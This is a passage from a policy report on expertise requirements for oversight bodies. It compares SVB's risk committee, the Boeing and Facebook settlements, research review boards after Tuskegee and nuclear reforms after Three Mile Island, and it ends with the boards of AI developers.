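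The law already required the reserved seat, and the April 2022 risk committee charter of SVB Financial Group (2022) required at least one member to have experience of managing risk at large, complex financial services organisations. Yet at about that time, Federal Reserve supervisors told the board's incoming chair that "the board lacked large bank experience", according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the bank's failure.

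Both statements can be true. One member may have met the rule's wording through work at an insurer or investment firm, while the board as a whole knew little about how a large bank operates. Or perhaps no member met it and the supervisors did not object. The review's governance chapter reports no breach of the requirement for an expert on the risk committee. Either the bank complied and having an expert on the committee did not prevent the failure, or it did not comply and the Federal Reserve failed to enforce its own rule.

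The same regulation requires a large bank to have a chief risk officer. Early in 2022, the supervisors and the bank concluded that its chief risk officer lacked the experience for such a large institution. She left in April, and the bank found no replacement until December. The supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation, but decided not to because the bank was actively searching.

In May 2022, supervisors formally told SVB that its board did not oversee risk adequately and that its risk management and internal audit were ineffective. All three findings were still open when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's review lists them among 31 findings unresolved at the end of 2022. One director had told supervisors that year that controls always lag growth. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* attributes the failure directly to the board and senior managers.

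More expertise on the board might have helped, but only if the board also had better information. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says that managers did not give the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board did not hold them to account. SVB failed its own tests of whether it could survive a cash shortage, and managers responded to some of the bank's risks by changing the assumptions used to measure them. An experienced risk manager on the board would probably have asked to see the test results and the assumptions behind them. But one such director could not have made the rest of the board act on the answers, as the Co-operative Bank's deputies had found.

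The supervisors' own record is better evidence that expertise matters. While SVB had less than $100 billion in assets, a small team examined it, and one person typically covered several subjects, including liquidity, the ability to pay depositors on demand. That team gave liquidity the top rating. After SVB moved to the large-bank programme in 2021, a team that included specialists examined liquidity and found basic weaknesses throughout. It issued six findings, some of which concerned standards that apply to banks of every size. The new team also had more staff and more time, so expertise does not explain the whole difference. It still acted too slowly, and in August 2022 the team and its superiors still thought the weaknesses did not threaten the bank's survival.

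SVB had hired outside consultants to compare its risk management with the stricter standards for large banks, but the plan they produced also failed. By the summer of 2022 the bank had recruited risk officers from large banks, many of whom were still learning how SVB worked. People need time to apply experience they gained elsewhere, and a part-time director would need longer than a full-time manager.

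No new American expertise rule has followed, although most of the conditions that seem to favour one were present. An inquiry had blamed inexperience, a definition of expertise was available, and an agency was willing to act. In October 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises some banks, proposed that banks with at least $10 billion in assets should have a risk committee member experienced in managing the risks of a comparable firm. Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* found this wording vague and reported that few large banks had a director with formal risk management experience. The proposal would not have covered SVB, whose federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve. The FDIC withdrew it in March 2025.

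A commentary published by the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) argues for a much tighter rule, under which regulators would require direct experience of bank risk management on these committees. Each committee would need at least one member for each of four fields: credit, operations, technology, and market risk (including interest rates and liquidity). The proposal would also bar former regulators from bank boards to avoid conflicts of interest. This ban would exclude some of the few people who have examined risk at many banks. GARP trains and certifies risk managers, who would be in greater demand under the proposal.

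The Federal Reserve has since begun a second inquiry, described in its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, because its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, thought the first was too hurried and narrow. By July 2026 the contractor had reportedly asked for an extension and new terms. A letter published that month by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked the Federal Reserve's inspector general to examine whether the new review was wasting public money.

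## Orders and settlements that bind a single company

In 2019 Facebook agreed to create a board committee whose members can all understand a privacy policy, to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States. In 2021 Boeing settled a shareholder lawsuit against its board by agreeing to have at least three directors who know about aviation, engineering or product safety. Each company negotiated the wording of its requirement with an opponent that could otherwise have kept it in court, and no legislature voted on either requirement.

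### The 737 MAX crashes and the first lawsuit

Boeing 737 MAX airliners operated by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The model was then grounded for 20 months while Boeing improved its software and pilot training, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety*. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

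Two public pension funds, from New York and Colorado, led a derivative suit in Delaware against Boeing's directors. According to their lawyers' summary, Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, the complaint alleged that Boeing's leaders had replaced a culture of safety engineering with one of "financial engineering". In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claim against the directors go ahead. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), she found the funds had sufficiently alleged that the board had set up no system for reporting on airplane safety, which was as "mission critical" to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell. The funds had also sufficiently alleged that the board had not responded adequately to warnings, including press reports about the crashes. As in *Marchand*,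 the court decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

The funds' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, told the court that it would have been very difficult to prove that any director had failed in bad faith to create a system that could have prevented the Lion Air crash (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). He said the stronger claim was that, after that crash and before the next one, directors should have seen the need for closer oversight and for grounding the aircraft.

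The funds mainly accused Boeing's directors of not asking about safety and not reacting to a disaster. Neither claim depends on the directors being unable to understand aircraft, but an expertise requirement still followed, much as it had after Enron. The requirement had some basis. *D&O policy responds to Boeing's 737 Max settlement* (2021), a Bloomberg report republished by PropertyCasualty360, describes the shortage of directors with an aerospace or safety background as a shortcoming during the 737 MAX's certification.

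### What the settlement required

The parties filed the settlement in November 2021, and Zurn approved it the following February. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to Boeing, on whose behalf the funds had sued, so shareholders received nothing directly. HeraldNet reported that no director had to pay anything. The settlement was one of the largest ever in a derivative suit, but it equaled only about 1 percent of what the crashes had cost. The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) reports that the funds' lawyers could claim up to 12.5 percent of the settlement, or about $29.7 million.

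Insurance also helps explain why the settlement dealt with the board. The directors' policies covered at most $550 million, far more than the likeliest defendants could have paid themselves, so the funds treated that sum as the practical limit on what they could recover. Friedlander told the court that this made changes to Boeing's governance a priority. The funds negotiated those changes separately, mostly with Boeing's lawyers, and corporate governance staff from the New York comptroller's office helped draft them. If talks failed, the funds expected Boeing's board to appoint a special litigation committee, a group of directors that takes control of a derivative suit, and feared that they would then lose their chance to win the reforms.

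Boeing agreed to:

- elect one more director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight within a year, and ensure that at least three directors had such a background;
- write into its bylaws that different people must serve as chief executive and chair of the board;
- have its chief aerospace safety officer and chief compliance officer report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee;
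- run an ombudsperson programme for five years, so that employees could raise safety concerns.

The wording on directors is loose. The three must have "knowledge, experience, and/or expertise" in aviation or aerospace, in engineering, or in overseeing product safety (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Knowledge of any one of these fields is enough, and the engineering need not involve aircraft. A bridge designer would qualify, and a former airline executive who had worked only on ticket sales might too. The drafters wrote the requirement for Boeing alone, but many large manufacturers' boards could probably satisfy it already.

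Most of Boeing's board changed in these years, partly before the settlement. HeraldNet reported that eight of the 13 directors in office at the time of the crashes would be gone by January 2022, and that six new ones had joined. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in late 2019, but replaced him with David Calhoun, who was already a director when the aircraft crashed. Kelly Ortberg, an engineer who had run the aerospace supplier Rockwell Collins, succeeded Calhoun in 2024. Steve Mollenkopf, an engineer who had run the chipmaker Qualcomm, became chairman the same year.

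### The door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Federal investigators found that the plug's bolts were missing. Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier, had delivered the fuselage to Boeing with defective rivets, and Boeing's workers had to remove four bolts and open the plug to replace the rivets. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without putting the bolts back, made no record of the removal, and did not have the work inspected.

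The accident happened even though the settlement had been in force for almost two years and Boeing seems to have done more than its wording on directors required. Zurn found that every member of the Aerospace Safety Committee was an independent director with extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety, although she based this on the biographies that Boeing sends its shareholders. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting.

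Some of the directors' reports touched on similar problems. Boeing's workers "stamp" each manufacturing step to certify that it is complete, and an annual report to the audit committee in 2022 described new training to prevent faulty stamping. The 2023 report said that the rate of faulty stamping had held steady since 2021 and that the efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Both reports also mentioned letters of investigation and notices of formal action from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers. The shareholders who sued after the accident suspected that some of these letters and notices concerned missing removal records, but could not show that the directors knew their subject. A director who had run a factory would have had good reason to ask about them, but Zurn's ruling does not record whether anyone did.

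The board reacted faster to the door-plug accident than it had to the Lion Air crash, when its slowness became the strongest part of the case against its directors. This time the safety committee met within a day and twice more in the following week, and some of its members visited the factory on January 18. This looks like real improvement, but the board had much less to decide. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours and later that month limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month. The directors never had to choose, as their predecessors had, between keeping a profitable aircraft in service and grounding it themselves.

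Shareholders sued again over the accident. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes the case as a chance for the court to expand directors' liability when a company fails again after reforms. Five of the fifteen people the funds had sued over the crashes were also defendants in this suit. Zurn, who had since joined Delaware's Supreme Court but returned to the lower court for this case, dismissed it in August 2026.

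The shareholders had filled 95 pages with reports the board had received, and argued that nearly all were red flags. Zurn thought most were at best "yellow flags" about the ordinary risks of building aircraft, and that many had nothing to do with the missing bolts. She also warned that the argument would turn thorough reporting, which the law encourages, into evidence of disloyalty. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks clearly and to keep records of how directors dealt with them. The reforms the funds had won in 2021 thus helped protect Boeing's directors in 2026. This is fair to directors who try, but a board can satisfy the courts while the same mistakes continue in the factory.

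One company's history is poor evidence on whether expert directors make aircraft safer. Boeing changed its directors, managers, committees and reporting lines at about the same time, and during the pandemic it also laid off many workers and hired new ones. Nobody can count the accidents that the safety committee may have prevented. The investigators traced the missing bolts to "systemic nonconformance issues" in production, which even an expert part-time committee would struggle to fix in two years. But the case does refute the stronger claim that a qualified, active and well-informed committee is enough to prevent a serious safety failure.

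### The Justice Department's agreements with Boeing

Federal prosecutors also tried to change Boeing through a deferred prosecution agreement, which the company accepted in January 2021. The Justice Department charged Boeing with a crime concerning the FAA's evaluation of the 737 MAX but promised to drop the case if the company met the agreement's terms. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation, and to meet a long list of compliance obligations, including one to "foster a culture of ethics and compliance with the law".

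After the door-plug accident the department decided that Boeing had broken this agreement, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty to a felony. The federal judge rejected the plea deal, observing among other things that the government had monitored Boeing for three years and that it was still unclear how the company had breached the agreement. In May 2025 the two sides instead signed a two-year non-prosecution agreement, with another $444.5 million for the families of those killed in the crashes. The judge disagreed with dropping the case but dismissed it that November at the department's request, as Wicho (2025) reports in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*. As of December 2026, the non-prosecution agreement has months left.

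The judge's complaint points to an advantage of requirements about directors, which is that they are easy to check. Anyone can count three directors and read their biographies, whereas people can disagree about whether a company of 150,000 people has fostered an ethical culture. But such a requirement may have little to do with how the company builds aircraft.

### Facebook's privacy committee

The FTC brought its case in 2019, alleging that Facebook had violated a 2012 privacy order. Facebook neither admitted nor denied this, but agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC (2019) put at about 9 percent of the company's revenue and 23 percent of its profit for the previous year. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement.

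The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) gave Facebook 120 days to create an Independent Privacy Committee, made up entirely of independent directors who meet the "Privacy and Compliance Baseline Requirements". Each member must have "the ability to understand corporate compliance and accountability programs", be able "to read and understand data protection and privacy policies and procedures", and have any other privacy and compliance experience reasonably necessary for the job.

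This requirement is closer to the stock exchanges' rule that every audit committee member be able to read a balance sheet than to the SEC's definition of a financial expert. It sets a minimum standard for every member but does not require any of them to be a specialist. A lawyer who had overseen compliance at a bank could probably meet it without knowing how Facebook's systems store data or share it with outside developers. The clause on experience could demand much more or almost nothing, depending on how strictly one reads "reasonably necessary".

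#### Who appoints and removes the members

A second committee, the Independent Nominating Committee, interprets the clause by judging whether each candidate is independent and meets the baseline. It must do so by the time the candidate takes the seat. The board needs the nominating committee's recommendation to appoint or remove a member of the privacy committee, and to appoint or nominate any director.

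These powers limit Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled about 60 percent of shareholder votes in 2019, according to Open MIC's *Regulator Fines Facebook $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy*. But the definition of independence is partly circular. The order excludes the company's officers and employees. Any other director counts as independent unless the nominating committee, which must itself consist of independent directors, thinks that some relationship would interfere with their judgement.

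Removing a privacy committee member from the board is harder still. Facebook had to amend its charter so that shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to dismiss a member for good-faith work on the committee, even if they give another reason to get around the rule. (The FTC's press release mentions a supermajority of the board, but the charter amendment refers to shareholders.) With 60 percent of the votes, Zuckerberg would need the support of other shareholders with almost 7 percent. A controlling shareholder can dismiss an ordinary expert director at will, and the amendment directly addresses that weakness. Shareholders can still decline to re-elect a member, however, so one who expects to lose the seat at the next election may still be cautious.

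#### How the FTC checks compliance

The privacy committee gets information from an outside assessor as well as from Facebook's managers. The assessor examines the privacy programme after its first 180 days and then every two years for twenty years. Facebook chooses the assessor, but the privacy committee and the FTC must both approve the choice, and Facebook can dismiss the assessor only if a majority of the committee agrees. The assessor must look for gaps in the programme and explain why the evidence supports each finding, and may not rely mainly on what managers assert.

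The committee and the assessor meet every quarter, and managers are absent for part of each meeting. Facebook gives the assessor its written reviews of new or changed products that pose a material risk to privacy at least 21 days before each meeting. The company also needs the committee's approval to appoint privacy compliance officers and a majority vote of the committee to remove them. SVB's directors had no comparable arrangement, and their managers gave them inadequate information about risk.

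Zuckerberg must personally certify each quarter that the privacy programme complies, and each year that Facebook has met the whole order. The annual certificate is the main outside check on the directors' competence. The assessor examines the programme but has no duty to test whether committee members understand it, so the FTC would probably learn of an unqualified member only through its own inquiries. It can demand documents, interview employees and take sworn testimony.

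The order also states that it does not expand directors' legal duties. This provision serves much the same purpose as the SEC's safe harbour for financial experts and removes one reason for a privacy specialist to refuse the seat.

### How orders compare with general laws

Section 407, on audit committee financial experts, is the most useful general law to compare with the two agreements, because it also came from a scandal and concerns a board committee.

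| | Boeing settlement | Facebook order | Section 407 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Final about three years after the second crash | Committee due within 120 days of the order | Law within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy; duty began about a year later |
| Who must qualify | At least three directors | Every member of the privacy committee | One audit committee member, unless the company explains why not |
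| Definition | Any of three broad fields | Ability to understand programmes and policies, plus necessary experience | Five attributes, all required |
| Enforcement | The parties, through the court | The FTC and the Justice Department | The SEC |
| Duration | Five years for the ombudsperson | At least 20 years | Until Congress repeals it |
| Reach | Boeing | Facebook | Companies that file annual reports with the SEC |

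An order or settlement can take longer to reach than a law takes to pass. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in less time than the pension funds needed to get past Boeing's motion to dismiss. Once both sides sign, though, the duty can take effect sooner, because no agency has to draft regulations, invite comments and phase it in. Objections from other companies helped to defeat the SEC's proposal on cybersecurity experts, but nobody had to consult Facebook's competitors about the privacy committee. Skipping these steps also means that few outsiders test the wording before it takes effect. Boeing's shareholders did have a chance to object in court before Zurn approved their settlement, and one sent lawyers to do so.

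The agreements are weakest in how precisely they define expertise. Both definitions are looser than the SEC's, even though each binds only one board, probably because the company has to agree to the terms. Boeing and Facebook had little interest in a definition that would rule out most candidates, and their opponents had other priorities, such as a large penalty or better safety reporting. A judge or agency could impose a stricter definition without the company's consent, but only after the company lost the case.

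The Facebook order is by far the strongest of the three on enforcement. Its $5 billion penalty was for allegedly violating a 2012 order, which had evidently not been enough on its own, and the company now knows what another violation could cost. No outside assessor or agency oversees Boeing's promise about directors, so enforcement depends on shareholders noticing a breach and going back to court.

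The Facebook order lasts 20 years, and that term normally restarts if the government sues over a violation, so the company cannot just wait for public anger to fade. However, a definition of privacy knowledge written in 2019 may suit the company badly by the end of the term. The order expressly invites Facebook to seek changes as technology develops, but only in two sections on users' data, neither of which concerns the board.

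The narrow reach of these agreements is the hardest problem to fix. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission*, no comprehensive federal law governs how American companies handle personal data, so other companies with as much of it had no duty to create a privacy committee. The FTC's majority expected the penalty to deter them, but a company can respond to that threat by hiring better lawyers just as easily as by appointing better directors. An agency or a group of shareholders also needs leverage over a company before it can negotiate. In these two cases, the leverage came from hundreds of deaths in one and an alleged breach of an earlier order in the other. California obtained commitments from OpenAI without a comparable disaster because the company needed the state's consent to restructure.

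## Composition rules for research ethics and nuclear safety committees

The committees that review medical experiments and nuclear plants judge whether dangerous work should go ahead and on what terms. Their job is narrower than that of Boeing's directors, who weigh aircraft safety alongside sales, mergers and executives' pay. American rules require a committee that reviews experiments on people to include at least one non-scientist, while the nuclear reforms that followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident mostly added engineers.

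### From Tuskegee to the review boards

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began working with the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, to record the natural course of syphilis. The researchers enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

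In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, traces today's protections for research subjects to the Tuskegee scandal. Tuskegee was the best-known abuse, but researchers in the 1960s had also injected live cancer cells into elderly patients, according to GAO's *Scientific Research* (1996). The National Research Act of 1974 required organisations that wanted federal health money for research on people to set up an institutional review board (IRB). The board reviews each study before it starts and can approve it, reject it or demand changes.

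Regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies adopted in a common form in 1991 set the mix of members. An IRB needs at least five members. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Human Subjects Brief History*, they must include a scientist, a nonscientist and someone unaffiliated with the institution. One person can be both the nonscientist and the outsider. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020), the members must also together have enough professional competence to review the research that their institution commonly conducts.

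A board cannot hold a legally valid meeting without a nonscientist present, though it can meet without its chair. *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, a note from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS), describes the university's boards as "dead in the water without our nonscientist".

The regulations do not define a nonscientist (Isidor, 2003, *IRB members should be knowledgeable, diverse*). In guidance that St. Olaf College repeats for its own researchers, the federal office that oversees the boards describes a nonscientist as someone whose training, background and occupation would incline them to view research from outside any biomedical or behavioural discipline. A lawyer or a minister would normally qualify, and a retired pharmacist probably would not. The test covers only what a person has not studied, so a board cannot use it to judge whether a candidate will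 ask questions.

### Why the rule requires non-specialists

The regulations call for varied membership to promote "complete and adequate review" and to win more respect for the board's advice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2001) attributes that respect to members' differences in race, gender and culture and to their sensitivity to community attitudes.

The Tuskegee study strongly supports the first reason. The health professionals who ran it knew that penicillin treated syphilis, and they withheld it for almost thirty years. Another syphilis specialist on the team would probably have changed nothing. Enron's directors had also understood much of what they approved, yet Congress responded by asking for a financial expert. After Tuskegee, the government brought outsiders into decisions about research, which better addressed the cause of the failure.

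An IRB must also decide some questions on which scientists have no special authority. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, lists four conditions for approval. Researchers must minimise the risks, the risks must be reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge, participants must give informed consent, and the study must protect their privacy. The first condition is largely technical. For the second, the IRB must judge how much danger some people should bear so that others can learn something, and a scientist in the same field may value the knowledge too highly. A layperson is arguably the better judge of consent, because specialists stop noticing their own jargon.

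There are good objections to relying on a nonscientist member. The rule requires a nonscientist to be present but not to agree, and that person may have only one vote in five. Lay members also depend on the scientists to explain a protocol (the written plan of a study), much as part-time directors depend on managers. And a nonscientist does not necessarily resemble the people in the study. A white lawyer in Alabama in 1932 might have seen nothing wrong with the Tuskegee experiment. The language on race and culture responds to that problem, but it does not specify a number of seats.

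IRBs can fail even at checking what participants are told about risks, the task that suits laypeople best. Kutz describes a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever, diarrhoea and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the IRB had not made sure that the researchers told participants about them.

### The undercover test of 2009

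GAO's investigators made up a medical device company and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several official examples of a "significant risk" device. The investigators wrote a vague protocol from material on the internet, forged a researcher's medical licence and career history, and sent everything to three independent IRBs, which are private boards separate from the institutions whose research they review.

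One board approved the study unanimously and recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". It had accepted the investigators' false statement that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, and it never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol. Its main request was for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand.

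The other two boards stopped the study by asking technical questions. One asked for the animal results. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and asked when and where the tests would take place. The investigators withdrew because they lacked the expertise to invent answers. An employee of one board later called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest he had seen there.

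The first board caught a flaw that any careful reader could find but missed the ones that required some knowledge of devices. This suggests that a technically competent reviewer helps, but Kutz does not report who sat on the three boards, so the difference may have come from diligence. Looking up a device in the FDA's public database doesn't require medical training, and none of the three boards questioned the forged licence. The results are also weak evidence of how often IRBs fail, because GAO deliberately chose boards with light paperwork.

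ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* names the approving board as Coast IRB of Colorado, which had approved drug trials for major pharmaceutical companies. After the test, Coast agreed not to take on new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed.

GAO also invented an IRB, with fictitious officials and a mailbox for an address, and HHS registered it. HHS then accepted an "assurance" from the fake device company, which had named the fake board as its reviewer. An assurance is a promise to follow the ethics rules, which researchers must give before they can receive federal money. The law required HHS to consider whether such a board was adequate. Its office had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and assurances a month, and officials told GAO that closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

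Meanwhile a real company, attracted by advertisements that promised "Fast Approval!", asked the fake board to let one of its clinics join a trial involving invasive surgery. The research was private and involved no FDA-regulated product, so the board could have approved the request without registering. The government's rules on who must sit on an IRB had no effect, since nobody checked that the members existed. HHS later added a notice to its website that registration does not mean it has evaluated a board's competence. By contrast, regulators assess the competence of anyone a British or euro-area bank appoints as chairman.

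### Inspections since then

The United States has about 2,300 IRBs. GAO's 2023 review found that HHS's human research office aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021.

In 2024 the FDA calculated that inspecting every review board it oversees once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times its current number. At the current rate, the average board is inspected about once every fifteen years. The FDA also found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years. As of December 2025, GAO still listed its recommendations on inspections as open, and HHS said that staff cuts had slowed its work.

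The growth of independent boards also weakens part of the case for lay members. These boards reviewed 48 percent of research on certain experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. Over the same period, mergers, some financed by private equity, reduced their number. Since 2020 HHS has required a single board to review most of the multi-institution research it supports. A lay member may therefore have to judge community attitudes in places they have never visited. Some policymakers also worry that boards earning money from reviews will put volume ahead of care, and a rule about members' backgrounds does not remove that incentive.

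No government agency has measured how well IRBs protect people. GAO found no validated way to do so, and suggested surveys of participants, outside audits of meetings, and mock protocols like its own fake study. HHS convened experts to discuss options in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new measure. Kutz cites GAO's 1996 finding that some boards spent only one or two minutes on a study, often mostly on the consent form. Boards with mixed membership may focus on the consent form when rushed because it is the one document every member can understand.

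### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

President Jimmy Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. It concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but this did not happen. Because of its findings about Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, it also recommended that the regulator set higher standards for licence holders, including the "kinds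 of expertise that must be within the organization". Unlike the Senate's inquiry into Enron, the commission identified missing competence as a cause.

#### An engineer on each shift

After the accident, the NRC required plants to have a shift technical adviser, an engineer who could help the operators work out what was happening in an emergency. The adviser also studied experience from normal operation. The role was originally designed to be independent of the operating staff, so the adviser could question a diagnosis the operators had already settled on.

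That independence did not last everywhere. In 1982 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time experts, endorsed a plan to combine the adviser's job with that of the senior operator. It later acknowledged to the NRC that this moved away from an independent adviser, but still supported it. The NRC's staff expected combining the jobs to improve diagnosis on shift and spread knowledge between engineers and operators. But a senior operator with an engineering degree then has to check his or her own decisions. An independent adviser avoids this but may find it harder to make the operators listen, just as the deputy chairmen of the Co-operative Bank struggled to make Paul Flowers listen. The NRC eventually let plants choose either arrangement.

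The NRC's new rules for advanced reactors keep the requirement for engineering help in a looser form. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March that the rules were complete. Under the text in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, a plant licensed under these rules must explain how engineering expertise will be available to the shift in all conditions, in case the operators meet a situation that their procedures and training do not cover. The engineer does not have to be on site or independent of the operators.

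The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) staffing rules define expertise in two parts. The person must be familiar with the plant's operation, and must have either a bachelor's degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science, or a professional engineer's licence. An inspector can verify the degree or licence in minutes. The familiarity requirement excludes a well-qualified engineer who has never studied the plant. Boeing's settlement did not require such specific knowledge, since it accepted directors from any branch of engineering. The NRC must also approve the staffing plan before it licenses the plant.

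#### Separate safety groups

The Kemeny Commission recommended that every nuclear company have a safety group that reports to senior management. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1981), which guided the staff who reviewed licence applications, describes such a group. The group should have at least five full-time engineers at the plant, each with an engineering degree and two to four years' experience, including one or two in nuclear power. They should study accidents and faults at other plants, check maintenance and operations at their own, and report at least monthly.

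The group should report to a technically minded off-site executive who is not responsible for producing power. A plant earns nothing while it is shut down, so an engineer who recommends a shutdown should not depend for promotion on the manager responsible for its output.

The review plan was guidance, and applicants could propose an alternative, but a plant's own licence documents could still bind it to a requirement. One set of technical specifications held by the NRC, for a two-reactor plant, states that the group "shall be composed of at least five, dedicated, full-time engineers". The same document lets the group make detailed recommendations about procedures and equipment but does not give it power to stop the reactor. Such a requirement is less secure than a general regulation because a company can ask the NRC to amend its own licence.

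#### The industry's own inspectors

The Kemeny Commission did not think regulation would be enough, and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". It suggested that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had just created, might write those standards and evaluate plants independently. It also wanted companies to share reports of faults quickly, so that operators had warning of problems found at other plants.

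INPO was voluntary in that no statute created it. It lasted, and it co-wrote the NRC's *The United States of America Seventh National Report* (2016), the country's official account of its nuclear safety. An industry body can recruit inspectors who have run reactors, which a public agency may struggle to do. But INPO's members pay for it, and it does not publish its evaluations of individual plants, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict it is.

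The United States then went decades without a comparable accident. The reforms may explain this, but serious reactor accidents were also rare before 1979. The industry also changed its training, control rooms and emergency procedures in the same years, so the record cannot show how much the shift engineers, the safety groups or INPO contributed.

### Mixed committees and technical ones

A committee that mixes specialists and laypeople protects against assumptions that specialists share, and the Tuskegee syphilis study is the case for this design. A technical committee catches errors that laypeople cannot see. At Three Mile Island, for example, even a thoughtful layperson in the control room would have had no reason to doubt an indicator light that made the relief valve look shut. The better design therefore depends on whether overseers are more likely to misunderstand the danger or to understand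 it and accept it too readily on other people's behalf.

Many dangerous activities carry both risks. The IRB rule addresses this by requiring scientists and nonscientists to sit on one board. China's ethics review committees and some corporate AI ethics boards have a similar mix. The nonscientist then takes part before anyone is exposed to the risk. But a five-person board that must include at least one layperson may have no member who knows the particular device or drug under review.

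The Kemeny Commission instead proposed two bodies. A committee of up to 15 people would oversee both the regulator and the industry. Its members would include experts in public health, emergency planning and nuclear safety, at least one state governor, and members of the public. The existing Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would continue as an "independent technical check", with more staff and the right to raise any safety issue in licensing hearings. The commission wanted the Advisory Committee's members to stay part-time, fearing that full-time federal employment would compromise their independence. A separate technical committee lets experts work in more depth, but the mixed committee could not have stopped a reactor from starting. It would only have reported to the president and Congress, at least once a year.

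Carter set up a mixed committee by executive order in 1980, but it never became permanent. The technical committee still exists, with a smaller role. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the statutory minimum and to send it only "novel or noteworthy" issues. The new rules for advanced reactors therefore drop its review of some licence renewals. Because the committee is required by statute, only Congress can abolish it.

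## Who sits on the oversight bodies of AI developers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, and two of its members are AI safety researchers. OpenAI did not have to appoint researchers, because its agreements with state governments cover directors' independence but not their knowledge of AI. Anthropic relies partly on a trust that elects most of its directors, and none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI.

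### OpenAI's board and the crisis of 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the causes of the dismissal are still contested, although an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety.

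The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it was defeated because it could not make OpenAI's staff and investors accept the decision, and the company could not operate without them. Ignorance of AI does not explain the defeat, since one of the directors who voted to remove him was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the best-known researchers in the field. Of the directors who took part, only Adam D'Angelo still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

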